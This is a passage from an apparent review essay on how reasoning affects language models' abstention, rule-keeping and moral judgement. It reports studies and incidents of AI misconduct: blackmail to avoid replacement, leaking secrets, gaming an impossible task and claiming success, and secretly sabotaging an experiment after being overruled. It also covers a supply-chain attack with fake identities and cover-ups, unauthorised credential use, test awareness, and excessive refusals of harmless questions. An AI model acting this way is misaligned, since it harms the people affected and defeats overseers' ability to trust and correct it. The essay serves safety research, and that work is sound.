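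An early doubt falls short of a settled judgement, and it would mean less if R1 also expressed such doubt about answerable questions. Still, this resembles what Yang and colleagues found. The models could identify a problem when it was pointed out or when they were first given the question, but this often had no effect on what they did next.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention much more widely, with over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some lacked necessary details. For example, one question about a dog's drug dose gave the amount per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Others rested on a false premise, concerned events after the model's training, or had no known answer.

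Two of their comparisons nearly isolate the effect of reasoning training, because they compare a reasoning model with the ordinary model it was built from: Llama 3.3 70B with a version trained on R1's reasoning, and Qwen2.5-32B with s1.1. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects in which these models had improved most. As in Fan's study, the chains of thought expressed more uncertainty than the final answers.

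A one-paragraph instruction describing when to abstain improved the results for both kinds of model, with little increase in unnecessary abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this fixes an underlying inability to reason about uncertainty. But if such an instruction can change the behavior, some of the failure must come from what the models have learned to treat as an acceptable reply. Both studies used models from 2024 and early 2025, so their abstention rates shouldn't be read as estimates for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

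### Why a reward for correct answers favors guessing

The usual reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, gives a model one plausible reason to answer regardless. Suppose its best guess has a probability p of being right:

expected reward for guessing = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

expected reward for abstaining = 0

Guessing is better than saying "I don't know" whenever the model has any chance of being right, even 1%. In a group of eight chains where only one guess is correct, GRPO gives that chain an advantage of +2.65. A chain that says "I don't know" gets −0.38, the same as a wrong answer, so training makes both less likely.

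A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer loses c points, guessing raises the expected score only when p is greater than c / (1 + c). With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3 points, when it is more than 75% sure. This requires the model to estimate its own chances reasonably well, and the ratings Yuan and colleagues collected suggest that some models can't do so in words.

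The calculation doesn't quite apply to the train question, because no guess about the distance is correct. But if every training problem has a known answer, a model is never rewarded for reporting that a problem has none, so it may carry the habit of answering over to questions that have no answer.

Kirichenko and colleagues found some direct support for this explanation in Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved during the first two stages, which used example answers and human-style preferences, but got worse after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

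### o3 and Claude Opus 4

Some reasoning models decline to answer rather than guess. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer as many as 70% of the factual questions in some tests. On questions about real people, o3 refused far less often and gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but it also made more errors.

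One question was how "the allegations" had affected the career of Asa Benveniste, a poet and publisher. o3 replied that they had not affected it, because Benveniste died in 1990. That reasoning is valid, but o3 accepted the false premise that there were allegations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are not reasoning models, corrected the premise, and the two Claude models declined to answer.

A model that refuses more often doesn't necessarily have better judgement. Claude Opus 4 also refused to write about Sarah Fisher Ames, a sculptor whom o3 described correctly. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of correct to incorrect answers. If the Claude models had mainly refused questions they would have gotten wrong, their remaining answers should have been more accurate than o3's, assuming the models knew about the same amount. The refusals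 apparently reflected general caution more than a good sense of which answers were unreliable.

OpenAI turned off web browsing for these tests to provoke errors, and notes that the questions are almost trivial for current models that can look things up. The practical skill is then recognizing when to search. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5, released that August, was significantly less likely to make things up.

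### Knowing when to stop

A reward that ignores length does not train a model to stop when further reasoning is useless. Fan and colleagues counted the steps in chains of thought by splitting them at blank lines. R1 wrote about 21 steps for an ordinary GSM8K question and about 54 when a number was missing, although doubt usually appeared by the second step. QwQ-32B, another open reasoning model, wrote about 98. In much of this text, the models repeatedly reread the question and guessed at what the user might have meant.

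Some of that effort is reasonable. A person who suspects a number is missing will reread the question, because people overlook numbers more often than they are asked unanswerable questions. But after two or three readings, another is very unlikely to reveal the missing number.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that longer reasoning made two open models more accurate but no better at deciding when to abstain. They cut off s1.1's reasoning at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With higher limits, the model answered more of the answerable questions correctly. On unanswerable questions, it abstained no more often in the GSM8K-based set and less often in another set of mathematics problems. The team saw the same trend in the Llama model trained on R1's reasoning, but got mixed results when they varied o1's reasoning effort.

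The same reward can be changed to discourage long deliberation over a missing number, and o1's shorter chains suggest that such deliberation is avoidable. Thoria and colleagues' results suggest that whether to stop early has to depend on the problem. More text along the same lines is unlikely to help a model that has committed to a wrong approach, but it may help one that is undecided.

### Framing, anchoring and order

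A chain of thought can be valid at every step and still depend on something that should make no difference. If a cafeteria manager accepts a supplier when told that 90% of its apples are sound, but rejects it when told that 10% are bruised, at least one of those decisions doesn't fit the evidence. Psychologists call this a framing effect. Anchoring is a similar bias, in which an early number pulls later estimates toward it even when the number is irrelevant.

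According to Song and colleagues, language models show both biases. They are also sensitive to the order of information and tend to favor information that agrees with what came before. The survey traces these tendencies to three sources. Models learn from text by people who have the same biases, human feedback can strengthen the biases further, and the network's design contributes to order effects because each token can draw only on the tokens before it. Methods that reduce a bias in one setting often fail in another.

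Written steps could reduce framing effects, because a model that converts "90% sound" and "10% bruised" into the same number of good apples removes the difference before it decides. But written steps could also make anchoring worse. If an anchor affects the first written estimate, every later step builds on that estimate. Something similar happened when Claude 3.5 Haiku adjusted its value for a cosine to match the answer a user had suggested.

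In the hint experiments, the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 also changed their answers to match hints. This can be reasonable, because a Stanford professor's opinion is some evidence about a science question. Changing an answer because a percentage is worded differently is a much clearer sign of bias, since the wording is not evidence about the apples.

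## Safety: whether reasoning about a rule leads to keeping it

A model can weigh the evidence correctly and still do something its instructions forbid. Suppose a model orders food for a cafeteria and must get a manager's approval before spending more than $500. To keep this rule, the model has to know it, notice when it applies, give it enough weight against other aims, and act on its conclusion. It can fail at any of these steps.

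| Stage | How the model could fail |
|---|---|
| Knowing the rule | Nobody has told it about the limit. |
| Noticing that the rule applies | It places two $300 orders with one supplier and doesn't recognize them as a single $600 purchase. |
| Giving the rule enough weight | It notices the limit but decides that running out of lunch would be worse. |
| Acting on the rule | It concludes that it must ask the manager, then sends the order anyway. |

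A chain of thought should help most with noticing that a rule applies, because the model can write the rule down next to the facts of the case. Its effect on how much weight the model gives the rule is harder to predict, since the model can also write down reasons to make an exception. The text may not give the model's real reasons, so working out which stage failed always involves some guesswork.

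### Training a model to recall written rules

Before late 2024, developers mostly used written safety rules to decide which answers to reward. The model saw only the resulting examples and had to infer the rules from them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that teaches a model the text of the rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. OpenAI used this method for its o-series reasoning models, including o1 and o3.

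OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It gives the model a prompt and the relevant rules, and the model writes a chain of thought that refers to the rules, followed by an answer. A reward model that is given the rules filters out the poor examples. OpenAI then deletes the rules from the prompts and trains the model to imitate the remaining chains and answers. Because the rules now appear only in the chain of thought, the model has to learn to recall them. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the same reward model scores new answers against the rules. People write the rules but don't have to write or label the example answers.

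OpenAI published o1's chain of thought in response to a disguised request for a payment method that the police couldn't trace. The model worked out what the user wanted, recalled the policy on helping people break the law, concluded that it had to refuse, and did so.

OpenAI reports that o1 gave fewer harmful answers than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and also refused fewer harmless requests. Both results matter, because a model could avoid harmful answers by refusing everything. The improvement also carried over to situations unlike those in the training data. But o1 differs from the other models in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from reasoning about the rules.

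The method may also teach a model to recite the rules without removing the tendencies it had before training. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), in which a stronger reasoning model teaches a weaker one, attributes unsafe behavior to the base model that the training started from.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides the best recent evidence that reasoning models can become better at keeping rules. It compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on several tests in which the model works as an agent and could overstep its instructions.

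| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a second model that had blocked a risky command | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way around a warning, such as "access denied" | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions it found on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused harm in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
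| The same, with a written policy on when to ask for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The test with the planted target is the most demanding at the noticing stage. OpenAI gave the models extremely hard cybersecurity problems and left an easier target in the system that ran the test. Nothing blocked the models from attacking it, so they had to recognize for themselves that it was off limits. Astra solved only 1.3% of the assigned problems and failed the rest without ever attacking the easier target.

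The last two rows show that adding the written policy more than halved Sol's rate of harm, which suggests that Sol often failed because it lacked the approval rule or failed to detect when it applied. The policy made little difference to Astra, so restating the rule would probably not prevent most of Astra's remaining failures.

OpenAI also took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past work and had both models produce the next turn with simulated tools. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's responses (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). In one flagged response, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications for a user when it found a secret access token in a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol did, despite receiving fewer flags. OpenAI attributes such behavior in coding mainly to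 eagerness to finish the task and to treating anything not clearly prohibited as allowed.

These results show that training can make a reasoning model better at keeping rules, but they don't show that reasoning caused the improvement. Sol is also a reasoning model, and OpenAI made changes between the two models ranging from the data in the first stage of training to the grading in reinforcement learning, which penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions.

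OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, promises customers "greater confidence in Astra's judgment". A LessWrong critique with the same title accepts that Astra is safer than Sol in practice, but objects to the broader claim that it is better aligned (that its behavior better matches what people intend). The critique argues that OpenAI should say "better on the evals" if that is what the company means.

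### Why reasoning training could weaken refusals

Training a model to reason could also make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Kirichenko and colleagues found that this training made the models they tested less likely to abstain when a question was unanswerable. Abstaining and refusing are both ways of declining to answer, so a model trained only on problems with solutions might do less of both.

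Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) has models deliberate about a written specification when they answer. It cites SafePath, which aims to prevent harmful reasoning by aligning the model early. According to the subtitle of *Safety Tax*, which it also cites, safety alignment makes large reasoning models "less reasonable", so developers may have to give up some reasoning ability to restore the refusals.

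Comparing a model with reasoning on and off helps show the effect of reasoning, because the training is the same in both cases. The 2025 joint exercise by OpenAI and Anthropic included a few such comparisons, and in some of them reasoning made the model worse at following rules.

### o3 and Claude Opus 4

Part of that exercise tested whether models follow the developer's instructions when a user tries to override them. In one test, the model had to keep secret a password in the developer's instructions. OpenAI reported perfect scores for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In longer conversations where the user's requests conflicted with the developer's instructions, the two Claude models did slightly better than o3. That comparison is unfair to o3, because OpenAI's testers had found these conversations by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models.

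In a separate example, Claude Opus 4 reasoned correctly about a rule but broke it in its reply. Its instructions were to compare each message with a password and return an empty reply if they didn't match. When a user asked it to repeat its instructions, the model identified this in its chain of thought as an attempt to get the password and decided to return nothing. Its reply instead explained that the message did not match the password, and included the password in the explanation.

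Reasoning seemed to help against requests that disguise a harmful purpose. o3, o4-mini and the two Claude models resisted these much better than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't reason before answering. OpenAI's automatic grader made many mistakes, especially when a model redirected a request instead of refusing it outright, but the gap between the two groups was too large to be explained by those mistakes.

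The results were different when the models acted as mathematics tutors, who had to guide students without giving them the answer while users offered all kinds of reasons for an exception. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking turned off did far better than Claude Opus 4 with thinking turned on. o3 also did very well. When o3 failed, it had often accepted an appeal to authority or kindness as a reason to override its instructions. Reasoning gives a model more opportunity to consider what a user says, including bad arguments.

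Giving a rule more weight isn't always right either. In another test, the developer told the models to speak only in poems, and the user described a friend who seemed to be having a severe allergic reaction. Every model gave direct medical advice instead of a poem. A Claude model wrote in its chain of thought that saving a life should take precedence. The test counted this as a failure to follow instructions, but OpenAI regards it as the right behavior, and most people would agree.

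OpenAI also ran 13 tasks, 100 times each, to look for scheming, which here means breaking a rule or cheating on a task and often lying about it afterward. The reasoning models were not consistently better or worse than the others. At each company, one reasoning model had the lowest rate and another the highest. Claude Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than off. In one task, o3 had to sort a million numbers in under a millisecond. It identified the task as impossible, planned tests its program would pass anyway, and reported full success.

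According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, Anthropic's own tests of both companies' models found o3 better aligned than Claude Opus 4, but o4-mini, another reasoning model, often looked more concerning than either Claude model. Whether a model reasons is evidently a poor guide to how well it will behave under this kind of pressure.

### Models that named the objection and went ahead

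The best-known examples of failure at the weighing stage come from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in 2025. In its main scenario, a model manages email for a fictional company and has instructions to serve American interests. It learns from the emails that the company is changing direction, that an executive named Kyle will replace the model that afternoon, and that Kyle is having an affair. The emails also suggest that persuading Kyle won't work and that nobody else can step in, so blackmail appears to be the model's only way to protect its goal.

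Anthropic tested 16 models, with 100 runs each, and varied the motive. In one version, the replacement model had the same goals as the model being tested, so the only motive was the threat of replacement. In another scenario, the model faced no threat but could leak secret military designs to a rival company that shared its goal.

| Model | Blackmail, with threat and conflicting goals | Blackmail, with threat only | Leak, with conflicting goals only |
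|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

When Anthropic removed both motives, no model blackmailed anyone and the only leak was one by Llama 4 Maverick, so the models didn't misbehave at random. But no single figure describes a model's general behavior. GPT-4.1 blackmailed Kyle in 80% of runs when it had a goal to protect, and in none when it faced only replacement.

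In several chains of thought, the model stated the ethical objection to an action before taking it. Grok 3 Beta called blackmail "risky and unethical", then reasoned that it might still be the most effective option, given the threat and the lack of time. DeepSeek-R1 listed the breach of confidentiality as a risk but decided that national security outweighed it. Going by the text, these models identified the relevant rule but gave it too little weight.

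Two further experiments with Claude Opus 4 support this reading without relying on the chains of thought. In the first, Anthropic added instructions not to use people's personal affairs as leverage and not to disclose confidential information. Blackmail fell from 96% to 37%, and leaks fell from 96% to 75% in a version of the leak scenario that included both motives. The model often broke a rule that was written in its instructions, so ignorance of the rule can't explain those cases. In the second, Anthropic changed the model's assigned goal in the leak scenario. The model leaked the designs in 84% of runs when its goal was to promote individual autonomy, and in 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first. It could evidently keep documents confidential, but how often it did so depended on the goal it was given.

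The experiments don't show that reasoning caused the harm. Anthropic prompted every model to deliberate before acting, including those without reasoning training, and did not report what the models do when they act immediately. A model might also have chosen blackmail first and then written the reasoning to support it.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, models took harmful action against real people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI. AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking ability, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). It ran seven models, with 122 attempts in total. To measure the most the models could do, it gave them internet access and turned off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity.

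AISI found 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to solve its challenge by adding malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent people messages and files to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code, and it hid instructions where other AI systems might follow them. One agent publicly offered to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

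The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed data leaving the system through an anonymity network and stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that only human vigilance prevented it in several cases. It has since searched about 40,000 older evaluation transcripts for similar behavior, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

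AISI gives several reasons for the behavior. The challenge was very hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the model to treat it as unsolvable within the intended limits. But the model also overstepped in runs where it had the instructions it needed. Nobody had told it to leave real people alone, because AISI had not thought that models with safety training needed that instruction.

The fake identities and the edited activity make sense only if the model expected people to object. They are therefore hard to reconcile with a failure at the first stage, though the missing instruction could suggest one. It is less clear whether the model noticed that these people were real. AISI called the evidence mixed and could not say how far the model believed it was in a fictional test. It also could not say how likely such behavior is in other settings, because it had seen only a few events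 under very specific conditions.

Anthropic had reported other cases in which Claude reached real systems, and some of these are easier to explain as failures to notice. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on July 30, in which internet access was accidental, from AISI's test, in which it was deliberate. A later Anthropic assessment covers four such accidents. In each one, the instructions falsely told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. If Claude believed this, it had less reason to think that anyone could be hurt.

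AISI then built a simulation based on the supply-chain attacks and tested GPT-6 Astra in it. According to OpenAI's system card for Astra, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules of the challenge didn't mention internet access. When the rules more explicitly prohibited internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. A clear rule worked much better here than in Anthropic's blackmail scenario.

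In a subset of runs selected as more likely to go wrong, Astra considered the limits of its task in every chain of thought, yet still often exceeded them. It tried to ask the user for permission in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automatic messages, sometimes after identifying them as automatic in its chain of thought. Astra more often treated an unclear limit as one it could cross than failed to notice that there might be a limit.

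### Artificial scenarios and suspected tests

Researchers designed most of these scenarios to produce bad behavior. Anthropic repeatedly revised its blackmail prompts to make Claude models more likely to misbehave, and deliberately closed off the honest options. Anthropic notes that the models preferred ethical methods when they had any. The rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office.

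Real cases have since made it harder to dismiss such behavior as a product of fiction. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up to the blackmail study, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe an autonomous agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The researchers also note that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

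Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In one version of the blackmail scenario, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. The model called the situation a test in 64.8% of 500 runs and real in 21.4%. It blackmailed Kyle in 6.5% of the runs it called a test and 55.1% of those it called real. This suggests that tests may understate the danger. But the model's statement may not reflect what it assumed, and it may have called the situation real partly because it was already going to blackmail him.

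The same problem affects the good results. Suspicion of being tested appeared in 9.6% of Astra's replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% of Sol's. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's output showed this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on it. Apollo Research, an outside group, tested Astra for deception and found the same suspicion in 41.1% to 50.6% of runs, depending on the reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior in these tests were not substantial evidence in either direction. AISI gives a similar warning about its own tests of Astra, because a model may act differently outside a simulation.

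Suspecting a simulation could also make a model more likely to attack. A model that correctly recognizes a simulation may attack because nobody can be hurt, and its attacks would then reveal little about what it would do in reality. AISI raises this possibility for Astra, but adds that in earlier incidents other models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting.

### Failing to judge, or judging by other goals

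A model that describes blackmail as unethical and chooses it anyway may have judged the situation accurately but given more weight to another goal. Lynch and colleagues argue that this problem and poor judgment need different safeguards, and their simulations include examples of both.

In one, a startup founder who was closing the company asked GPT-5.5 to send investors a final notice stating that $180,000 was left to distribute. The files showed a $35,000 transfer to the founder and a lawyer's instruction not to send any notice until she had approved the figure. GPT-5.5 sent all 11 notices. When the founder later asked, it removed the transfer from the company's records. It refused only when he wanted to change the minutes of a board meeting. It never wrote that it was helping to conceal fraud, so it may not have connected these facts.

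In another run of the same scenario, GPT-5.5 recognized that the notice would mislead investors and refused to send it. In a third, it sent the notice, found stronger evidence of fraud and warned the investors without the founder's knowledge, although he had told it to stop. It had missed the problem in the first run, so the same model acted differently in all three runs when given the same kind of evidence.

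Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the clearest example of a model acting on other goals. While working on a simulated research project, it objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself, but the project leader overruled it. Gemini reasoned that canceling the experiment would alert the team, so it secretly replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and reported that everything had gone well. It admitted this only when the leader asked directly. Over 20 runs, it interfered secretly in 11 and openly in eight. Only one of the other 11 models interfered secretly, in a single run, although many placed holds or changed files and told the team.

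Gemini knew what the team had decided and that its colleagues would object to what it was doing. It reasoned well enough to find a gap in the software and hide the result. It broke the rule against deceiving its supervisors because of a moral objection, so a lack of concern for ethics doesn't explain what it did.

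## Ethics: moral answers and moral competence

A model can object to something on moral grounds and still act badly, as Gemini did when it secretly sabotaged its colleagues' experiment. A model can also give a morally good answer for reasons unrelated to morality.

Suppose a school cafeteria has nine apples for twelve hungry children, one of whom, Maya, has eaten nothing since yesterday. Someone asks a model how to share the apples, and it recommends giving Maya a whole one and dividing the other eight among the rest. Most people would accept that answer, but it doesn't show whether the model picked Maya because of her hunger or because her name came first in the question.

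### Performance and competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, the ability to produce them because of the morally relevant considerations. Both versions of the apple-sharing model perform well, but only the one that responded to Maya's hunger shows competence.

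The difference appears when the case changes. If someone lists the children in another order, a competent model still gives Maya the whole apple. If Maya has had breakfast and Tom hasn't, it gives the apple to Tom. A model that chose by the order of the names could get both cases wrong, even though its first answer was fine. This is why Haas and colleagues consider competence important for predicting how a model will behave and for deciding how far the public should trust it. UAB, one researcher's university, gives the example of a model that decides who receives an organ transplant.

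Haas and colleagues name three difficulties in testing for moral competence. The first is that models can imitate moral reasoning. They learn from text full of moral arguments, so a model can reproduce a good argument about hunger and fairness even if neither affected its choice.

The answer to a moral problem can also depend on many kinds of facts. Whether Maya should get a whole apple may depend on allergies, on what the school has promised the parents, and on whether lunch arrives in ten minutes. Some of these facts are not moral in themselves, and each matters in some situations but not in others. Researchers who design a test that changes one fact therefore have to establish whether the change should affect the answer.

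The last difficulty is that people hold different values. One parent may think equal shares matter most, while another thinks need does. A model used worldwide will have users who hold each view, so matching one group's verdicts is a poor standard. Haas and colleagues recommend combining adversarial tests, designed to make an apparent ability fail, with confirmatory tests, meant to find positive evidence of it.

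Reading the chain of thought doesn't solve the problem of imitation, because the chain may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A model could write about Maya's hunger and still base its answer on the order of the names.

### The same models with thinking off and on

The most direct test of what reasoning adds to moral answers is *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026), which gave five models 100 moral scenarios, three times with thinking on and three times with it off. The scenarios included trolley problems (whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five), everyday violations of loyalty or fairness, and current disputes such as predictive policing. Each model had to give a yes-or-no verdict and name the ethical framework it had used. The options included utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences, and deontology,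 which judges them by duties and rules.

| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdict changed | Stated framework changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Thinking seldom changed the verdict, but in every model it changed the stated framework more often. Some of these changes are probably ordinary variation, because even within one mode, a model's three answers gave different verdicts on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios and different frameworks on 4 to 22. Madur compared the majority answers, which reduces this variation but doesn't remove it.

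With thinking turned on, the models also reasoned by very different amounts. Qwen3.5 wrote 80 times as many reasoning tokens as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote 33, about a sentence or two. Claude's verdicts may have been stable because it hardly reasoned, although Gemini wrote 16 times as much as Claude and changed its verdict just as rarely. Google doesn't let users turn Gemini's thinking off completely, so the comparison for Gemini was between minimal thinking and slightly more.

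With thinking off, all five models agreed on 79 scenarios. On the other 21, Madur counted how many of the 10 possible pairs of models gave the same verdict. A split of four models against one leaves 6 agreeing pairs, and a split of three against two leaves 4. The average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 with thinking off to 6.7 with thinking on. Agreement rose on 10 of these scenarios, fell on 4 and stayed the same on 7.

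That increase is weak evidence that reasoning brings models together. A rise this large would occur by chance about 2.6% of the time, but Madur made around 20 comparisons, and the result isn't statistically significant after correcting for that. On a second measure of agreement, the change likely falls between a slight decrease and a large increase. Madur also chose the disputed scenarios using the models' answers with thinking off. If some of those disagreements were due to chance, agreement would rise when the models answered again, with or without reasoning. On four of the 79 scenarios where the models had agreed, one model gave a different answer once thinking was on.

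Madur recommends thinking mode where fairness matters, because it made some models treat different groups of people more consistently. The test used ten cases, each in three versions that varied details such as nationality, age or religion. With thinking on, the number of cases in which a model's verdict depended on the version fell from three to one for DeepSeek and from two to one for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5. It stayed at one for Claude and Gemini. This is encouraging, but the improvement amounts to only four cases across three models.

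Madur wrote the scenarios without a panel of ethicists and set no correct answers, so even a firm result would show only whether verdicts change, not whether they improve. Agreement among the five models is a poor substitute for correct answers, because models with similar training could agree on a mistake.

The stated framework may change so easily because models mix frameworks. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had three models reason about moral questions in four steps, and another model divided 100 points among five ethical theories for each step. The highest-scoring theory changed in 55% to 58% of the moves from one step to the next. It often had only about 35 points, so a small shift in the mixture can change which theory scores highest.

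Mixing moral theories also seemed to help. In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, structured steps raised agreement with the benchmarks' answers from 53.8% to 60.8% when the models could use any theory. When they had to keep to one theory, agreement with structured steps was 53.4%. A model that names a different theory each time may therefore reason no worse than one that always names the same one.

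### Scoring the argument instead of the verdict

When several verdicts are defensible, researchers can grade a model's reasoning instead of its verdict. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for grading reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. In some dilemmas, a user asks for advice, such as whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show affection. In others, the model itself has to act, for example as a research agent that could bend the reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

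Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, with weights from +3 for something critically important to −3 for something critically harmful. A second expert reviewed each set of criteria. A language model then checked which criteria a chain of thought or a final answer met. A perfect score of 100 requires meeting every positive criterion and no negative one. About 39% of the criteria concern identifying the relevant considerations, and 24% concern explaining how they interact. The rest concern being clear, giving useful advice and avoiding harm.

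The results were disappointing for the models of the time, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Neither a model's size nor its scores in mathematics, code and science predicted how well it did, which suggests that skill at moral reasoning does not come automatically with skill at checkable problems. The models also favored some ethical theories, particularly utilitarianism and Kant's theory of duty.

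Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the benchmark underestimated the models. It compared their ordinary answers with philosophers' lists of what a good analysis should contain, and no sensible answer mentions everything on such a list. So for 100 of the dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar had each model write its own list of criteria, as the philosophers had done. The benchmark's judge then checked how many of the philosophers' points appeared in the model's list.

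| Models | Philosophers' points in the model's list | Score for an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.6–89.0% | 68.2–71.9 |
| Four small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) | 81.2–86.2% | 53.5–58.4 |

Across the 11 models, the models' lists also contained 5,748 points that the philosophers' lists lacked, while the philosophers' lists contained 2,542 that the models' lists lacked. This is strong evidence against the idea that models miss most of what matters in a clearly described dilemma.

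Zhu and Lazar also argue that the philosophers had broken their own instructions, which required criteria general enough for most good answers to meet. GPT-5.4 flagged 44% of the criteria as too specific. After Zhu and Lazar had these rewritten, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

### Listing considerations and weighing them

The small models' results make the optimistic reading harder to accept. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model from 2024, covered 81.2% of the philosophers' points. On average, the frontier models led the small ones by only about 3 points when writing lists but by about 15 when writing answers. So almost any language model can write these lists, and strong models differ from weak ones mostly in other abilities.

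A list of considerations for the apple problem might include need, equal treatment, allergies, the children's feelings and the parents' wishes. A model could write much the same list for almost any question about sharing food. Two people can agree on the whole list and still disagree about the hard part, which is deciding whether Maya's hunger justifies giving eleven other children less, and how hungry she would have to be.

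Many of the models' extra points were general in this way. The largest group (2,559) concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting both sides fairly or connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. The philosophers contributed slightly more unique points than the models about consequences, harms and benefits (917 against 878), and theirs more often concerned effects specific to the case, such as damage to someone's career. Zhu and Lazar concede that some of the models' additions may not count as moral considerations.

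The rewritten criteria have a similar weakness. Zhu and Lazar note that some of the philosophers' criteria required an answer both to identify a consideration and to explain how it affected the overall reasoning. Such criteria are harder to meet, but meeting them is also close to what weighing means. To the extent that the rewriting removed these requirements, the test became less about weighing. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, another small model, scored 89.0, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 90.2.

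Zhu and Lazar still conclude that models can weigh considerations, though they accept that criteria of this kind can't test whether the final recommendation fits the argument. Their evidence that models can identify considerations is much stronger than their evidence that models can weigh them.

They make a stronger objection when they argue that nobody can call a score of 60% poor without knowing how people would do. *MoReBench* provides a rough comparison. Experts wrote analyses of about 500 words for 30 of the dilemmas, with one group arguing for an assigned conclusion and another for the alternative. The high-quality analyses from the two groups averaged 53 and 55 out of 100, while the models in Zhu and Lazar's rescoring got between 63 and 75 under the original criteria. This doesn't show that the models reason better about morality than the experts, because *MoReBench* notes that longer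 answers tend to score higher on tests of this kind by having more chances to meet a criterion. But it suggests that a modest score is weak evidence of poor reasoning, and that the test rewards coverage.

### Noticing what matters

In all these tests, the description of the dilemma largely reveals the moral problem, because it leaves out most irrelevant details and uses words like "steal" or "lie". In real life, someone may read a long account of a busy morning in the cafeteria, with deliveries, a broken dishwasher and a new cook who signed the allergy sheet without looking at it. The reader has to notice that the signature matters more than the dishwasher.

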